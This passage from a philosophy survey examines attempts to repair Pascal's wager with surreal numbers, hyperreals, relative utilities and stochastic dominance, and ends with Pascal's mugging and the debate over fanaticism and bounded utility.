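Easwaran and Monton admit that nobody could physically roll dice in this way, but they maintain that a person should do what an idealised version of herself would end up doing, which is to wager for God outright. This is another premise that Pascal never stated, and it is harder to accept than principle N. A real person who rolled a million-sided die every morning for fifty years would have less than a 2 per cent chance of ever getting a one. It is hard to see why she should be bound by the result of uncountably many rolls that she will never make. Principle N gives her a simpler reason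 not to roll at all, which is that wagering outright offers a much better chance of the reward.

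## Can a different treatment of infinity remove the tie?

Several number systems and one new way of measuring utility remove the tie by giving a better chance of salvation a higher expected utility, so a Pascalian no longer needs a separate rule like principle N. But then even a tiny improvement in the chance of an infinite reward tends to outweigh every finite good.

After arguing that the wager is invalid, Hájek set two requirements for a repaired version:

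- **Overriding utility:** Salvation must outweigh every other value in the calculation, so that the exact probability of God's existence doesn't matter.
- **Distinguishable expectations:** A smaller chance of ending up wagering for God must mean a lower expected utility.

Pascal's ∞ meets only the first requirement, and an ordinary finite prize meets only the second. Hájek looked for values of salvation that would meet both.

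### Surreal numbers

Hájek's main proposal is to replace ∞ with a surreal number. John Conway built these numbers in stages, placing each new one between a set of smaller numbers and a set of larger ones already built. The number with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on below it, and nothing above it, is the infinite number ω (omega). Unlike ∞, it obeys the usual rules of arithmetic, so ω/2 is smaller than ω and ω + 1 is larger. Hájek prefers Conway's system to Georg Cantor's better-known infinite numbers because the wager needs numbers like ω/2, and Cantor's system has no infinite number smaller than ω.

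If salvation is worth ω, the Mass example comes out as follows.

| | Chance of salvation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Attend Mass | 0.05 | 0.05ω + a finite amount |
| Toss a coin | 0.02505 | 0.02505ω + a finite amount |
| Stay away | 0.0001 | 0.0001ω + a finite amount |

The expected utility of attending Mass exceeds that of staying away by 0.0499ω, plus or minus a finite amount, so the difference is infinite. This arithmetic keeps the factor of 500 that disappeared under Duff's, and the woman should go to Mass under the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility. Every act still has infinite expected utility, even tying a shoe, but Hájek thinks a Pascalian could accept this as long as the acts are ranked in the right order.

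Hájek offers three other repairs:

- **Ranked kinds of value:** Each outcome has an earthly value and a heavenly value. Any gain in expected heavenly value, however small, trumps any earthly gain.
- **Long-run averages:** One divides total utility by time and lets the time grow without limit. An endless heaven worth 1 unit a day averages 1, while an earthly life followed by nothing averages 0.
- **A large finite utility:** One finds the lowest probability that anyone, past or future, gives to God's existence (leaving out zero and the infinitely small), and makes salvation valuable enough to persuade even that person.

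### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek doubts that any of these repairs would have satisfied Pascal, who wrote that one added to infinity "adds nothing to it" and that whoever wins the wager wins everything. Adding 1 to ∞ leaves it unchanged, but ω + 1 is greater than ω, so a reward of ω + 1 would be slightly better than salvation. A reward of ω² would be infinitely many times better. The other repairs have the same defect, since they also allow a reward better than salvation. A heaven that averages 1 unit a day could have averaged 2, and God could have created a third kind of value that trumps the heavenly kind.

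A Pascalian faces a dilemma. If adding to salvation cannot improve it, halving the chance of salvation does not lower the expected value either, and the tie remains. If halving the chance does lower the expected value, something better than salvation is possible.

One way out is to suppose that people have a limited capacity for happiness and that salvation fills it. Hájek considered this and replied that one could then ask why God didn't give people a larger capacity. Hájek and Jackson report two further answers in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, a survey of recent work on the wager. Michael Rota suggests that salvation may be the best thing possible for humans as they are. Sylvia Wenmackers points out that a larger number on the scale doesn't show that any reward has that value. Her point seems right, since a tape measure can be longer than anything in the house. It greatly weakens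 the dilemma, though Hájek can still say that Pascal meant something stronger.

The dilemma is also less tight mathematically than Hájek believed. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, constructed a set of values that avoids it. The set contains the ordinary numbers, a top value I for salvation, and a value qI for each chance q of salvation. Three rules govern it:

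- Every qI is greater than every ordinary number.
- A higher chance is worth more, so 0.05I is greater than 0.0001I.
- Adding an ordinary number to qI leaves it unchanged.

Nothing in the set exceeds I, and I + I is undefined. Halving the chance of salvation makes that chance less valuable, but nothing is better than salvation itself.

A drawback of this approach is that finite goods can't break a tie. Suppose two churches would each give the woman a 0.05 chance of salvation, but one has a better choir. Both are worth 0.05I, so the choir makes no difference. With ω, the church with the better choir would be worth a little more. Herzberg proves that a rational person's preferences can fit his set of values, but only if that person is indifferent among all outcomes other than salvation. He calls this an orthodox position, but hardly anyone who hesitates to give up Sunday mornings is indifferent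 in this way. He also doubts that salvation is beyond improvement, since a saved person would presumably be happier still if her loved ones were saved too.

### Relative utilities

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, stops giving outcomes a value on their own. His measure, relative utility, compares two outcomes A and B with a third outcome Z that is no better than either. Where all the values are finite, it is a ratio of differences:

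U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z))

If Z is worth 0, B is worth 10 and A is worth 20, then A has a utility of 2 relative to B. For infinite cases, Bartha uses preferences instead, which lets him define infinite relative utility without using an infinite quantity. A is infinitely good relative to B if a person would give up B for any gamble between A and Z, however small the chance of A.

Bartha's rule is to maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome, which here is salvation. Salvation has a utility of 1 relative to itself, and every earthly outcome has a utility of 0 relative to salvation. Take someone who can believe at will and gives God's existence a probability of 0.1:

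- Wager for God outright: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1
- Wager for God only if a coin lands heads: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05

The coin toss is worth half as much, as it should be. In the Mass example, attending scores 0.05 and staying away scores 0.0001. These scores are the chances of salvation, so the ranking is the same as under principle N. Bartha adds a theory to support that ranking. He drops continuity but keeps the other standard axioms, including monotonicity, so the clash Jordan described in 1998 between monotonicity and maximising expected utility disappears.

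Relative utilities formally escape the dilemma. Salvation has a utility of ∞ relative to any earthly good, and adding 1 to that changes nothing, while halving the chance of salvation halves an act's score. But one can still imagine a reward infinitely better than salvation, and another infinitely better than that. Bartha discusses this "staircase" and answers that his theory doesn't commit anyone to the higher steps, so a Pascalian may consistently put salvation at the top. That is fair, but the Pascalian is then assuming that salvation is the best reward. By Wenmackers's argument, someone who uses ω can assume the same thing.

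The more serious problem is that Bartha's treatment makes the wager less persuasive. Calling salvation infinitely good in his sense already means preferring any chance of it to any earthly good. Bartha accepts this and says that the argument starts from that preference. But Pascal meant to convince an unbeliever that the bet is wise because the reward is so large. On Bartha's account, an unbeliever who wouldn't trade her present life for a tiny chance of heaven doesn't regard heaven as infinitely good, and the calculation gives her no reason to.

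### Ranking one eternity above another

*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) proves, for surreal numbers, the kind of theorem that justifies maximising expected utility, which Herzberg could not see how to prove. The theory also respects dominance: if one act is better than another in some circumstances and worse in none, it ranks higher even when both are infinitely valuable. Choosing the church with the better choir therefore ranks higher. Hájek and Jackson report that the theory ranks outright wagering above every mixed strategy, but does not imply that everyone with a positive credence in God should wager.

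Jackson and Rogers compare infinite rewards without introducing new numbers. Besides their two heavens with different odds of entry, they imagine an eternity of moderate happiness and an eternity of ecstasy. They rank these two much as Byl would, by the ratio that the running totals of happiness approach over time.

They then apply the method to an imaginary man called Peter, choosing among eight greatly simplified worldviews. He gives atheism a probability of 0.5 and Islam 0.03. Atheism has the highest expected value over the first hundred years but the lowest over ten thousand. As the period grows without limit, Islam comes first, because in this example its hell is endless and twice as painful as those of some rivals, and Peter considers no other exclusive religion with an endless afterlife more probable. The probability he gives atheism does not affect the final ranking.

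The newest proposal, Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), keeps the whole series of totals. It uses hyperreal numbers, another system with infinite numbers of different sizes, which mathematicians construct from endless sequences of ordinary numbers. A heaven worth 1 unit a day has running totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord treats that sequence as the number ω. (This is a different object from Conway's ω but plays the same part here.) A heaven worth 100 units a day is worth 100ω. If staying away from church brings an extra 1,000 units over the woman's life, then attending is worth 0.05ω and staying away is worth 0.0001ω + 1,000. Ord's values therefore include the 1,000 units from her free Sunday mornings, which Byl's limit drops because it gives only the ratio of 500.

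Neither method works for every afterlife. Suppose the days are worth 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on. The running totals swing between positive and negative, and whether Ord's sum is above zero depends on an arbitrary choice in the construction of the hyperreals. He treats such questions as indeterminate. Jackson and Rogers likewise set aside afterlives with no repeating pattern. Running totals also require the values to be added in some order. Days in heaven come in order, but the people in an infinite world do not, so applying the method to them requires a further assumption.

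### From ties to domination

If all infinite values are equal, all acts with some chance of an infinite good tie in expected utility. A treatment of infinity that breaks the tie makes any increase in that chance valuable. If salvation is worth ω, and entering the convent raises the woman's chance of it by one in ten million, then entering adds ω/10,000,000, an infinite amount, to her expected utility. She must therefore enter, as on the looser reading of principle N, but here the conclusion follows from maximising expected utility alone.

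Most of the repairs share it.

| How one values salvation | Is a greater reward possible on the scale? | Can a finite good outweigh a tiny gain in the chance of salvation? |
|---|---|---|
| ω | Yes | No |
| Ranked kinds of value | Yes, if there is a third kind | No |
| Long-run average | Yes | No |
| Multiples of I | No | No |
| Relative utility | Only if one assumes it | No |
| Large finite number | Yes | Yes |

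Giving salvation a large finite value is the exception. If it is worth a trillion units, a one-in-ten-million chance of it is worth 100,000 units, and the woman may reasonably stay with her family if they are worth more to her than that.

In the surreal version, finite goods decide between two acts only when the chances of salvation are equal or differ by an infinitely small amount, which may almost never happen. If tying a shoe has some chance of leading to belief, then tying the left one first may have a very slightly different chance from tying the right one first, and that difference would decide which to tie first. Breaking the tie between acts this way seems to make practical reasoning nearly as useless as the tie did, because choices would depend on differences that nobody can estimate.

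The same thing can happen among infinite goods. Bartha imagines two gods, Argle and Bargle. Argle offers an endless life of finite happiness at each moment, and Bargle offers an endless life of infinite happiness at each moment. If these are worth ω and ω², a one-in-a-trillion chance of Bargle's heaven, with an ordinary earthly life as the alternative, beats the certainty of Argle's. Bartha thinks it more reasonable to refuse the gamble. He proposes, as an optional principle, that if two rewards look infinitely good from an earthly standpoint, one should treat them as equal when choosing between gambles. He distinguishes this case from the ordinary wager because the ordinary Pascalian gives up only something finite. But the woman outside the convent could object, much as the person who refuses Bargle could, that she is being asked to give up a very good thing for almost no chance of a better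 one.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, suggests a way between the two extremes. His rule forbids an option only when another stochastically dominates it, meaning that the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. He compares a sure 10 units with a gamble that offers a 0.01 chance of an infinite reward and otherwise 9 units. Maximizing expected utility requires taking the gamble. Tarsney's rule permits either choice, because the sure thing has a better chance of yielding at least 10 units. If wagering for God requires no sacrifice, however, it dominates the coin toss, which removes the tie.

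This rule works like the strict reading of "all else equal" in principle N and has a similar weakness. On its own, it would let someone choose a 0.01 chance of heaven over a 0.99 chance to avoid a trivial expense, which Jeffrey would have found absurd. Tarsney notes that uncertainty about other sources of value can create further cases of dominance, so the rule may be less permissive in practice.

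### Very small probabilities and limits on value

The surreal numbers include ω and also infinitesimals, such as 1/ω, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If a man gives God's existence a probability of 1/ω and values salvation at ω, the reward adds 1/ω × ω = 1 unit to the expected utility of wagering. If religion would lower his utility by 2 units, he should not wager. A man whose probability is 1/√ω should still wager, because 1/√ω × ω = √ω, which is infinite.

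Hájek, following Oppy, mentions that someone might give God an infinitesimal probability because one can invent infinitely many gods and, with no evidence to favour any of them, spread belief evenly across them all. Pascal seems to have foreseen the problem, since he excluded cases with "an infinity of chances of loss against that of gain". Infinitesimals therefore allow some sceptics to reject the wager, but they do little to help the woman in the Mass example, who gives God a probability of 0.1. She could avoid the convent only if entering it added no more than an infinitesimal *extra* chance of salvation, and even slight evidence that nuns keep their faith better than other people would make the extra chance larger than that.

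Nicholas Smith has defended another suggestion, that a rational person may ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. This would help Pascal a little against Duff. With a threshold above 0.0001, the woman could ignore her chance of salvation if she stays away from Mass, and staying away would again have finite expected utility. But the coin toss would still tie with Mass. Nor would the principle rule out entering the convent, because her chance of salvation is about 0.05 whether she enters or not, which is too large to ignore.

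The right threshold is also hard to set. Hájek and Jackson describe a case in which a warlord will release a medicine that saves millions of lives if someone gives her a wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Handing over the wallet seems reasonable, even though snow there is extremely unlikely.

Removing infinity doesn't solve the problem either. In Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, a mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer's expected value is 100 happy days, and he hands over the wallet. Philosophers use the name "fanaticism" for the general view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, some larger finite good is worth more at that probability than the first good is for certain.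 So the large finite utility in the table protects the woman only as long as nobody offers her a larger one.

A limit on how valuable anything can be would protect her completely. If no outcome can be worth more than a million units, no reward with a probability of one in 10 quadrillion is worth a wallet. But a limit distorts ordinary choices near the top of the scale. Suppose a thousand years of bliss is already worth 999,999 units. A billion years can then add at most one unit. A person should therefore refuse to trade the thousand years for the billion if the trade carries a one-in-500,000 risk of losing everything, an expected loss of about two units, which is extraordinarily cautious. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept something like this caution or have intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. Hayden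 Wilkinson thinks these consequences are bad enough that one should accept fanaticism. Hájek and Jackson consider the question open.

Ord objects to a limit for a related reason, that it makes people change their values even in finite cases. He argues that people often adopt a limit because infinite expectations are hard to compare, and that hyperreals remove this motive. But the convent case gives a different motive for a limit, which hyperreals don't remove, because a ten-millionth of ω is still infinite.
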